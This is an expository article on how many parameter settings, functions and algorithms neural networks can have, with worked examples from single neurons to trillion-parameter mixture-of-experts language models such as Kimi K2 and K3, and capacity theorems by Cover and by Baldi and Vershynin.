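# Trillion-parameter neural networks and the number of algorithms they could implement

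## Parameters, functions and algorithms

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Its designers specify the steps of the calculation, and a training procedure sets the adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, by working through examples. Most parameters are weights, which multiply a value as it passes between parts of the network; others are biases, constants added to a sum whatever the input is. The largest published language models, the networks behind chatbots, have between one and three trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) gives a figure of 2.8 trillion for the model of that name, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

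A network's architecture, set before any parameter has a value, specifies how many layers it has, how many units ("neurons") each layer holds, and which neurons connect to which. In the simplest design, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the architecture determines the number of parameters. A layer of N neurons that receives M numbers has N × M weights and N biases. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) gives the total as the sum of these over all layers. A network with two inputs, a middle layer of two neurons and one output neuron therefore has (2 × 2 + 2) + (1 × 2 + 1) = 9 parameters.

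A parameter setting assigns a value to every parameter. An architecture with a given setting computes a function, which here means only the input-output behaviour. In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) strictly distinguish the collection of weights from the function it realises, and give each its own name. They also note that in machine learning the architecture is usually fixed in advance and training changes only the weights. The parameter-function map takes each setting to its function. An algorithm, which is distinct from both the setting and the function, is the step-by-step procedure that produces the output.

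If each of a trillion parameters could take only two values, the number of possible settings would be 2 to the power of a trillion, which has about 301 billion digits. Nobody could try them all, and training produces only one. What, if anything, can we infer about the trained network from the number of possible settings?

Training examples specify the correct output for a finite list of inputs and leave the output for all other inputs open. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that large networks can express an enormous number of functions that fit the training data, and that nearly all of these would do very badly on new data. Yet trained networks generally do well. Whether such a large number is a concern depends on how training selects among the parameter settings and on what exactly is being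 counted.

### How training moves

Training starts from a setting, usually a random one, and needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that adds up, over all the training examples, how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope and then repeats the procedure from the new setting:

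$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the setting of all the parameters, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Miani (2026) states in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that the step lowers the loss whenever the gradient is not zero and the learning rate is small enough.

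A network with one parameter shows why the second condition matters. Its output is w times its input, and the correct outputs for the training inputs 1 and 2 are 2 and 4. With squared errors, the loss is (w − 2)² + (2w − 4)², or 5(w − 2)², and its slope is 10(w − 2). Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is 20. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the loss falls to 5, 1.25 and about 0.31. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step takes w from 0 to 5, past the minimum at w = 2, and the loss rises to 45.

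Large models use refinements of the same rule. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with one trillion parameters that its makers first trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using their own optimiser, MuonClip. However large the model, a training run of a million steps visits only a million settings of the parameters, and the optimiser chooses each one from the slope at the previous one.

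The guarantee covers only one step, and Miani warns that the behaviour of gradient descent over many steps does not obviously follow from it. Petersen and colleagues prove that a small change in a network's parameters makes only a small change in its function, but that the reverse fails for every activation function in practical use (the activation function is the rule that turns a neuron's sum into its output). Two functions can be nearly identical even when no parameters that produce them are close together. So a network may have a very small error while its parameters are still far from the best ones.

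### A neuron with 36 settings

For a trillion parameters nobody can write out the parameter-function map. For three parameters it fits in a table.

A simple neuron might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, a weight of −1, 0 or 1 for each input, and a bias of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weights and bias can be set in 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 ways. With both weights at 1 and the bias at −1.5, the totals for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the neuron computes the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

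Each of the four possible inputs can have either of two outputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 conceivable functions. The table lists them all, with the settings in the order first weight, second weight, bias.

| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Settings that give it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Bias −1.5 with any weights except (1, 1); bias −0.5 with no positive weight | 12 |
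| Always fires | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Bias 1.5 with any weights except (−1, −1); bias 0.5 with no negative weight | 12 |
| Both on (AND) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1, −1.5) | 1 |
| Only the first on | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (1, −1, −0.5) | 1 |
| Only the second on | 0, 1, 0, 0 | (−1, 1, −0.5) | 1 |
| Neither on (NOR) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | (−1, −1, 0.5) | 1 |
| First on | 0, 0, 1, 1 | (1, 0, −0.5) | 1 |
| Second on | 0, 1, 0, 1 | (0, 1, −0.5) | 1 |
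| First off | 1, 1, 0, 0 | (−1, 0, 0.5) | 1 |
| Second off | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (0, −1, 0.5) | 1 |
| At least one on (OR) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1, −0.5) | 1 |
| Not both on (NAND) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | (−1, −1, 1.5) | 1 |
| All but "only the second on" | 1, 0, 1, 1 | (1, −1, 0.5) | 1 |
| All but "only the first on" | 1, 1, 0, 1 | (−1, 1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Exactly one on (XOR) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | None | 0 |
| Both the same (negation of XOR) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | None | 0 |

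The last two rows are empty, and no choice of weights and bias would fill them. The totals for 01 and 10 always have the same sum as the totals for 00 and 11, namely the two weights plus twice the bias. XOR would need both totals in the first pair to be above zero and both in the second to be at or below zero, so the sums could not be equal. Its negation fails for the same reason. The excluded share grows quickly with more inputs. A single neuron of this type, even with unrestricted weights and bias, can compute 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. The architecture therefore excludes some functions before training begins. Miani gives a general reason for networks whose parameters vary continuously: the functions that d parameters can reach form a set of at most d dimensions, inside a space of functions that usually has infinitely many.

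Different settings can give the same function. The 36 settings yield only 14 functions, and when the bias is −1.5, most changes to the weights do not affect the output. This overlap remains when the parameters are continuous. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) examines networks whose neurons output the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule, called ReLU, suits gradient descent far better than an all-or-nothing neuron, whose output is flat except where it jumps. The family of settings that give the same function has more dimensions in some regions of the parameter space than in others.

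The right-hand column matters most for the rest of the argument. Choosing "at random among the possibilities" could mean picking one of the 36 settings or one of the 14 reachable functions. A random setting gives a constant function, one that ignores its inputs, two times in three (24 of 36), while a random reachable function is constant one time in seven.

These proportions depend on the values the parameters can take as well as on the architecture. Mingard and colleagues study the same sort of neuron with continuous random weights. As they draw the bias from a wider range, the share of each constant function approaches one half, because a large bias outweighs the inputs. They also prove that if the neuron has no bias, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative independently of its size, then the neuron is equally likely to fire on any number of input patterns, from none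 up to all but one. With two inputs, "never fires" therefore gets a quarter of the settings, while "always fires" gets none, because the neuron cannot fire on 00 without a bias.

A second layer makes XOR possible. In the nine-parameter network described above, two such neurons receive the inputs and a third receives their outputs. If the first neuron computes OR, the second computes AND, and the third fires when the first is on and the second is off, the network computes "at least one, and not both", which is XOR. The network has 36³ = 46,656 settings, which cover all 16 functions but are spread among them much less evenly than a single neuron's settings. Each of the two constant functions has 20,896 settings, and together they account for almost 90 per cent of the total. Each of the twelve other functions that a single neuron can compute has between 392 and 408, while XOR and its negation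 have only 16 each.

### One function, several algorithms

One way to add 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 is to go from left to right and keep a running total: 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25, 31. Another is to add neighbours in pairs to get 4, 5, 14 and 8, add those in pairs to get 9 and 22, and add these to get 31. Both ways take seven additions. In the first, each addition after the initial one uses the result of the one before, so the additions must happen in sequence. The second takes only three rounds if the additions within a round happen at the same time. A network whose neurons could each add only two numbers would need seven layers for the running total and three for the pairs.

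With exact arithmetic, the two procedures give the same total for every list, so they are two algorithms for one function. On a machine that rounds after each addition, the totals can differ slightly, and then the functions differ too. The answer 31 could come from either procedure, but the intermediate results distinguish them, since 23 appears only in the first and 22 only in the second.

Two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. In a recurrent network, signals loop back, while in a feed-forward network they run only onwards. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows how to construct, for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, a feed-forward network that responds to every input in exactly the same way at that delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two.

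The nine-parameter network has 16 settings that compute XOR, and they do so in two ways. Eight use the recipe above, in which one middle neuron detects whether at least one input is on and the other detects whether both are. In the other eight, one middle neuron detects whether only the first input is on, the other detects whether only the second is on, and the output neuron fires in either case. Within each group of eight, the settings differ only in which middle neuron does which job and in whether each middle neuron outputs a 1 or a 0 when it detects its case.

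*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) distinguishes programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs can express the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function, as mergesort and quicksort both sort a list. In a neural network, a parameter setting corresponds to a program. The small network has 16 parameter settings that compute one function, XOR, using two different algorithms.

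The last of those numbers, the count of algorithms, depends most on judgment. A stricter judge might say that a neuron that signals with a 0 follows a different procedure, and so count more than two. Eight numbers in a fixed order can be bracketed for addition in 429 ways, and it is unclear whether these are 429 algorithms or a few types. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Once the permitted values are fixed, one can count an architecture's settings exactly, and its functions too, at least in principle, but counting its algorithms also requires deciding how small a difference should matter.

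## What released models disclose about their size

Counting an architecture's settings requires knowing how many parameters it has. That number is public for many of the largest language models because their developers release them as open-weight models, posting the trained parameter values for anyone to download. The release includes a configuration file that gives the number and sizes of the layers, so anyone can check the developer's figure by multiplication.

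The table lists the main models with a trillion parameters or more as of late November 2026. "Total" counts all of a model's parameters, and "active" counts only those used to process one token. The figures for Kimi K3 come from Kimi, those for DeepSeek V4-Pro from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Kimi K2 from Kimi Team. The rest come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of published models.

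| Model (developer) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | April 2026 |
| Multimodal model (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | November 2026 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | July 2025 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | September 2026 |
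| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 1 trillion | 52 billion | October 2026 |
| Ling 2.6 (Ant Group) | 1 trillion | 63 billion | April 2026 |

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reached 1.6 trillion parameters earlier in the year with LongCat-2.0, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) mentions a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that its developer previewed on 19 July without disclosing the full design.

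The Chinese company MiniMax may still release a rival to Kimi K3. NDTV reported in July that the company was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, for release as early as the third quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China's biggest AI model yet* (2026) added that MiniMax planned to open-source it. The latest MiniMax model in Raschka's catalogue, dated 19 October, has 428 billion parameters. No model in the catalogue up to 23 November has more than 2.8 trillion, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 4 November, is the same size as K3. The catalogue is one person's selection, so it could be missing a larger model.

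### Mixture of experts

Every model in the table has far more total than active parameters because all of them use a mixture-of-experts design. A language model of this type is a stack of layers, each with two stages. The first, usually attention, brings in information from other tokens in the text. The second, a feed-forward network, separately transforms the list of numbers that represents each token.

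In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small trained router. The router scores every expert for each token. The token passes through only the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. The division of labour among the experts comes from training, since developers do not assign them subjects.

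Mixtral 8x7B, a small example that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses as an exercise, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 47 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active for each token. If e is the size of one expert, summed over all the layers, and s is the size of everything that all tokens share, both in billions of parameters, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13. Subtracting gives 6e = 34, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters and the shared part about 1.7 billion. The guide's own breakdown, 5 billion shared and 5.25 billion per expert, gives the right total but would make 15.5 billion active. The amount of computation per token depends on the 13 billion active parameters, but the machine needs memory for all 47 billion because the next token may go to any of the experts.

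### Counting Kimi K2

The same arithmetic works for a trillion-parameter model. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, of which one is dense and 60 have 384 experts each. It represents a token as 7,168 numbers, and each expert has an inner width of 2,048. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, the model's card, gives the activation function as SwiGLU, which needs three blocks of weights: two take the token from 7,168 numbers to 2,048, and the third takes the result back to 7,168. One expert therefore has

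$$3 \times 7{,}168 \times 2{,}048 = 44{,}040{,}192$$

weights, and all the experts in all the layers have

$$44{,}040{,}192 \times 384 \times 60 = 1{,}014{,}686{,}023{,}680.$$

That is almost 98 per cent of the published total. For each token, the router selects eight of the 384 experts in a layer, and an additional shared expert processes every token. The table below adds these and the remaining parts. The width of the dense layer, 18,432, comes from a configuration file for a model of this type on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The attention row is the published 32.6 billion active parameters minus the other rows.

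| Part of Kimi K2 | Total, billions | Active for one token, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that the router selects from | 1,014.7 | 21.1 |
| Shared expert in each layer | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Feed-forward network of the dense layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Vocabulary tables at input and output | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Attention, routers and small items | about 6.1 | about 6.1 |
| Sum | about 1,026 | 32.6 |

The model uses about 3 per cent of its parameters on any one token. These parameters change from token to token, and in each layer a router that picks eight of 384 experts can choose about 10¹⁶ different combinations.

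The total parameter count is the relevant figure for the number of functions an architecture can compute. An expert that is not used for one token affects the output for another, so its weights are part of the parameter setting too. The active count measures the computation per token.

### What the headline figure leaves out

The sum in the table is about 14 billion less than the 1.04 trillion that Kimi Team give. The missing parameters are probably in an extra prediction layer, which some developers add to the end of a model to predict an additional token and speed up generation. The file on Hugging Face lists one. If it had 384 experts of the usual size, it would add 17 billion parameters and bring the sum to 1.043 trillion. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and Kimi Team's description of the architecture neither confirms it nor rules it out.

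Such discrepancies are common because developers have not agreed on what to count. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, the model card for DeepSeek V4-Pro's April preview lists 1.6 trillion parameters, and the card for the August version lists 1.7 trillion. This model too has an extra prediction block after its 61 layers. If that block is about as large as an average layer, it has some 26 billion parameters, and counting them could change the rounded figure if the exact total was already close to 1.65 trillion.

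Active parameter counts also depend on whether they include the vocabulary tables. The input table of Kimi K2 stores 7,168 numbers for each of about 164,000 tokens, nearly 1.2 billion parameters in all, but the model uses only one row for each token it processes. One could count the whole table as active or just 7,168 numbers. In Raschka's entries, the active count for a model from the Marin project excludes these tables, while the count for a coding model from the company Recursive includes the output table.

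Some recent models have much larger tables, which store entries for short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. Looking up an entry takes little computation, however large the table is. Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, notes that the usual figure for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 552 billion parameters, leaves out 196 billion in a lookup memory. Including them raises the total by 36 per cent. The headline figure for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is 125 billion. Adding the omitted 51 billion parameters in n-gram tables and 4 billion in extra prediction layers brings the total to 180 billion, or 44 per cent more. Meituan's November model has about 135 billion parameters in such tables, but its headline figure of 1.6 trillion seems to include them.

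A count of functions should include the lookup tables, since training sets their values and those values affect the output. The count can exclude an extra prediction layer if the model uses it only to draft tokens and the main network checks each draft before accepting it, because the layer then affects the speed of the output but not its content.

Active parameter counts can also be ambiguous, because a few developers now run some layers more than once per token with the same weights. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model in Raschka's catalogue, passes each token through its middle twelve layers three times. It uses 3.4 billion distinct parameters per token, or 5.4 billion counting each reuse. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Repetition adds computation and changes which functions the network can compute, but it adds no parameters, so it doesn't increase the number of possible parameter settings.

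The known disagreements about the size of models above a trillion parameters are a few per cent, too small to move any of them out of the range of one to three trillion.

### How the counts reached a trillion twice

OpenAI's GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. In early 2021, Google researchers described the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters that sent each token to a single expert per layer. Most developers did not try to match that size for several years afterwards.

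One reason was a result from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 dense models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. This works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on most tasks, although Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Gopher's training had used about as much computation but only 300 billion tokens. Developers then turned to smaller models and more data.

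Mixture of experts changed that trade-off, since a developer can add experts without adding much computation per token. Kimi Team kept the number of active experts at eight, varied the total number, and found that more experts consistently gave a lower loss for the same computation. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 8 times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as much computation as a model with 48 times as many. More experts also make the system more complicated to run, so the team chose a ratio of 48 as a compromise.

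Kimi K2 has 54 per cent more parameters in total than DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model whose design it follows, but 13 per cent fewer active ones. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar change in a model built for a South Korean government programme. Its developers raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256, which brought the total to 688 billion parameters, and kept the active parameters at 33 billion. They set the expert count to meet a target for total parameters, and chose 256 in particular because it is a power of two and divides evenly among the processors.

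Whether these models are large for their training data depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is 15 per total parameter and 475 per active parameter. DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, or about 21 per total parameter and 670 per active parameter. Chinchilla's rule was derived from dense models, where the two counts are the same, so it can't establish whether either model is large for its data.

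### Models without a published count

OpenAI and Google publish parameter counts for their open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B has 117 billion, and one of Google's Gemma 4 models has 25.2 billion. Neither company publishes counts for its leading commercial models, and Anthropic doesn't either. Alibaba has disclosed a lower bound for one closed model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, which has over a trillion parameters according to ITC.ua's *Alibaba introduces Qwen-3 AI with 1 trillion parameters*. The same article puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at "probably" 5 to 7 trillion but gives no source or method, so the figure is weak evidence.

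Outsiders have some clues to a model's undisclosed size, mainly its speed and price. They can test how well these clues work on open models, whose sizes are known.

A model's speed indicates its size because a processor must read every active parameter from memory to produce each token, and the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Dividing the number of bytes the hardware can read per second by the number of tokens produced per second gives the most data the model could read per token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) reports an output of 62 tokens per second for Kimi K3. If one chip does the work and reads 8 trillion bytes per second, a realistic figure for current hardware, it could read at most 129 billion bytes per token. Depending on the precision, that is 258 billion parameters at half a byte each, 129 billion at one byte or 65 billion at two.

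The true figure is 104 billion active parameters, so an outsider who assumed two bytes per parameter would have ruled out the correct answer. If eight chips share the reading, every estimate is eight times higher, up to about 2 trillion, and Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips. Speed also depends on whether the system drafts several tokens at once and on how many users the provider serves together, so it is not a reliable guide to size. Even a perfect estimate from speed would give only the number of active parameters, not the total.

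Price is no more reliable as a guide to size. ITC.ua gives the price of Kimi K2 as $2.50 per million output tokens, and Kimi launched K3 at $15, six times as much. If size rose in proportion to price, K3 would have 6.2 trillion parameters, more than twice the real number. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, the same calculation gives too low a number. Alibaba charged three times as much per input token for it as for its 235-billion-parameter model, which would suggest 705 billion parameters, but it has over a trillion. Price also depends on competition, demand and the company's margin, and nobody outside the company can separate these from the cost of running the model.

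Knowing part of the design helps less than one might expect. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, it had disclosed the total of 2.8 trillion and the selection of 16 experts out of 896. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that 50 billion parameters were active, which is exactly 16/896 of the total. The model card later gave 104 billion. It also allows a count of the experts: they have an inner width of 3,072, work on a compressed version of the token with 3,584 numbers, and occupy 92 layers, so together they have

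$$3 \times 3{,}584 \times 3{,}072 \times 896 \times 92 \approx 2.72 \text{ trillion}$$

weights, of which the selected ones account for 49 billion. The estimate was about right for the selected experts. It missed everything that all tokens share, which turned out to be more than half of the active parameters.

Estimates were off by a factor of two even for models with this much public information, so it would be unwise to include the closed models in the table. The largest of them might have fewer parameters than Kimi K3 or several times as many.

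### Size and ability

Comparisons between open models suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the missing figures matter less than they otherwise would. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active. Both figures are less than half those of the company's earlier V3.2, which has 671 billion and 37 billion. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the untuned version of V4-Flash outperforms that of V3.2 on a majority of benchmark tests. DeepSeek ran these evaluations itself, but it had no obvious reason to understate the performance of its own older model.

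Within one generation, size does help. The same report finds that V4-Flash is weaker than the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro at recalling knowledge and at the most complex tasks that require a series of actions. On reasoning tasks, V4-Flash comes close if it is allowed to produce more intermediate text before it answers.

Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) lists four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. The scores rise with the total number of parameters, from 43 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 52 for 32 billion, 54 for 80 billion and 57 for 235 billion. The largest model has nearly sixty times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 14 points higher, and part of that difference may come from improvements in training between April and October 2025, when Alibaba released the models.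 The scores do not consistently rise with the number of active parameters. The 80-billion model uses only 3 billion parameters per token but scores higher than the 32-billion model, which is dense and uses all of its parameters.

How much a larger model gains also depends on the test. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a month earlier. In Kimi's own comparison, K3 scores 93.5 against GLM-5.2's 91.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 42 against 13 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. The two models also differ in training, so the larger gap does not measure what the extra parameters contribute.

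Models with the same parameter count can have different abilities. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks after its first release, and that its scores in coding and cyber defence rose. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code share one text architecture, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot adapted K2.7 Code to long programming jobs by further training. In both cases, the extra training changed the values of the parameters but not the number of possible settings.

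## What counting theorems establish

A model's parameter count limits how many functions its architecture can compute, since each setting of the parameters computes only one function. Two other upper limits don't depend on the number of settings. One is the total number of possible functions on inputs of a given size, and the other is a geometric limit that holds even if every parameter can take any real value. The architecture cannot compute more functions than the lowest of these three limits.

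### Conceivable functions and possible settings

An input of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A function with a yes-or-no output assigns one of two answers to each value, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. For the neuron with two inputs, this gave 16 functions. For 100 inputs, the exponent alone is 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

The exponent is easier to work with than the number itself, and it equals the number of bits needed to single out one function from the collection. In *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Baldi and Vershynin (2019) define the capacity of an architecture as this exponent, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions the architecture can compute.

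P parameters of b bits each have at most $2^{bP}$ settings, so the capacity is at most bP bits, whatever the design of the network. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 4 bits, the number of settings is

$$2^{4 \times 2.8 \times 10^{12}} = 2^{1.12 \times 10^{13}} \approx 10^{3.4 \times 10^{12}},$$

which has about 3.4 trillion digits. The number of functions is smaller, because many settings share a function.

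The number of conceivable functions exceeds this figure once inputs reach 44 bits. A table of answers for every 43-bit input has 8.8 trillion entries, fewer than the 11.2 trillion bits in the parameters, but a table for 44-bit inputs has 17.6 trillion. In a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, slightly smaller than Kimi K2's, each token carries 17.3 bits, so 44 bits is less than three tokens.

Language models work with much longer contexts and choose a next token instead of answering yes or no. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are 160,000¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10⁵², possible contexts of just ten tokens. A table listing a next token for each context needs about 1.9 × 10⁵³ bits, while the model's parameters hold 1.12 × 10¹³. The model could therefore reproduce at most about one in 10^(5.7 × 10⁵²) of these tables.

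At 17.3 bits per context, 11.2 trillion bits are enough for a model to produce every possible combination of next tokens for at most about 650 billion contexts. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, study a version of this problem in which the network must match any prescribed probabilities for the next token. Their upper and lower limits on the number of contexts agree up to a constant factor, although the lower limit applies to transformers with a single layer. They also give numerical evidence that a model with just enough parameters to memorise its data can be trained to the lowest loss the data allow, so the limit is also relevant to what training can achieve.

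### The ways to cut a set of points

If the parameters can take any real value, there are infinitely many settings and bP gives no limit. The number of functions is still finite if the number of input points is finite. A neuron that fires when its total is above zero divides the input points with a flat boundary, which is a line when each point has two coordinates, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has more. Small changes in the weights shift the boundary, but the function changes only when the boundary crosses one of the input points.

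Thomas Cover, an information theorist, gave the number of possible divisions in a 1965 paper on pattern recognition. For N points in n dimensions it is

$$D(N,n) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

if the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Otherwise the formula gives an upper limit. The four inputs of the two-input neuron are the corners of a square, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. That is exactly the number of functions that the neuron reached with 36 settings, so real-valued weights would add none. For three inputs, the formula gives 128, while the true number is 104, because some sets of four corners of a cube lie on one plane.

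The proof adds the points one at a time. A line can divide three corners of the square in all eight ways. A line through the fourth corner can make six of these divisions, and moving it slightly puts that corner on either side, so each of the six extends in two ways. The other two extend in only one, so the total is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14. The two divisions that no line can make are XOR and its negation. In general, forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension from the problem, so D(N + 1, n) = D(N, n) + D(N, n − 1), and the sum follows.

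Every division is possible for up to n + 1 points in general position, and exactly half are possible for 2(n + 1) points. *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (Stojnic, 2024) uses "capacity" in another sense, which this threshold underlies, to mean the number of examples a network can fit. For a single neuron with many inputs and random examples, that number is about twice the number of inputs.

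Beyond the threshold, the possible divisions shrink rapidly as a share of the total. A neuron with 100 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input points, and Cover's formula limits its capacity to 100 × log₂(2¹⁰⁰) = 10,000 bits. Baldi and Vershynin cite a lower limit of n(n − 1)/2, which here is 4,950 bits. The neuron's behaviour can therefore reflect at most about 100 bits per weight, however many digits each weight has.

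### From one neuron to a network

Baldi and Vershynin extend this result to layered networks of all-or-nothing neurons in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Suppose the layers, starting with the inputs, have n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_L neurons, and let m_k be the size of the narrowest of the first k layers. If every layer before the output has at least four neurons, the capacity satisfies

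$$C \le m_1 n_1 n_2 + m_2 n_2 n_3 + \dots + m_{L-1} n_{L-1} n_L.$$ They also prove a lower limit with the same formula multiplied by a constant, provided that no layer is too small compared with the logarithm of the sizes of later layers.

The upper limit comes from adding up the capacities of the neurons. A neuron in layer k + 1 receives n_k numbers. If the narrowest layer up to layer k has m_k neurons, at most 2^(m_k) different patterns can reach that neuron, so Cover's formula gives it a capacity of at most m_k × n_k bits. Multiplying this by the n_{k+1} neurons in the layer and adding up the layers gives the upper limit.

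For a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons (the ones between input and output) and one output neuron, the limit is

$$100 \times 100 \times 100 + 100 \times 100 \times 1 = 1{,}010{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

A lower limit is harder to prove, because two networks with different hidden neurons may still produce the same output for every input. Baldi and Vershynin avoid this problem with a technique called multiplexing. They set aside a few inputs as an address and give each hidden neuron its own address. A hidden neuron applies its threshold function to the remaining inputs if the address inputs match its address, and otherwise stays off. The output neuron fires whenever a hidden neuron does. Setting the address inputs to a hidden neuron's address therefore makes the network compute that neuron's function, so changing any of these functions changes the function of the whole network.

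The 100-100-1 network is too small for the general lower limit, but multiplexing can be applied to it directly. Seven inputs provide 128 addresses, enough for the 100 hidden neurons, and the other 93 inputs are left for the threshold functions. Each hidden neuron then contributes at least 93 × 92 / 2 = 4,278 bits, for a total of at least 427,800 bits. With real-valued parameters, the capacity therefore lies between about 0.43 and 1.01 million bits.

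The stored parameters have far fewer bits than that. The network's 10,100 weights take up 161,600 bits at 16 bits each, and its 101 biases add 1,616.

| Upper limit for the 100-100-1 network | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| All functions of 100 inputs | 1.27 × 10³⁰ |
| Geometric limit, for any precision | 1,010,000 |
| All settings at 32 bits per parameter | 326,432 |
| All settings at 16 bits per parameter | 163,216 |

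So precision is the tighter constraint in this network. Real-valued parameters can implement at least 2⁴²⁷·⁸⁰⁰ functions. Even 32-bit parameters have fewer possible settings than that, so rounding to 32 bits must lose most of these functions. The geometric limit would be lower than the precision limit only above 99 bits per parameter.

The formula doesn't cover the models in the previous section because they have attention layers and smoother activation functions. For ReLU, Baldi and Vershynin report that a single neuron has only slightly more capacity than an all-or-nothing neuron, and they conjecture that roughly the same is true of whole networks. The limit of bP bits doesn't depend on this conjecture because it holds for any design.

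The formula also shows that depth matters little to the count. A network with n₁ inputs and W weights has a capacity of at most n₁ × W bits. Under the conditions for the lower limit, any network whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input comes within a constant factor of this maximum. Spreading N neurons evenly over L layers gives a capacity of the order of N³/L², so adding layers without adding neurons lowers the capacity. Baldi and Vershynin conclude that deep networks tend to compute fewer functions than shallow ones but more "interesting" ones, though capacity doesn't measure how interesting a function is.

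### Universal approximation and hard functions

Introductions to neural networks often state that a network can approximate any function. This claim comes from universal approximation theorems, which allow the network to be as large as the function requires. The theorems are therefore compatible with the tiny shares above, which apply to networks of a fixed size.

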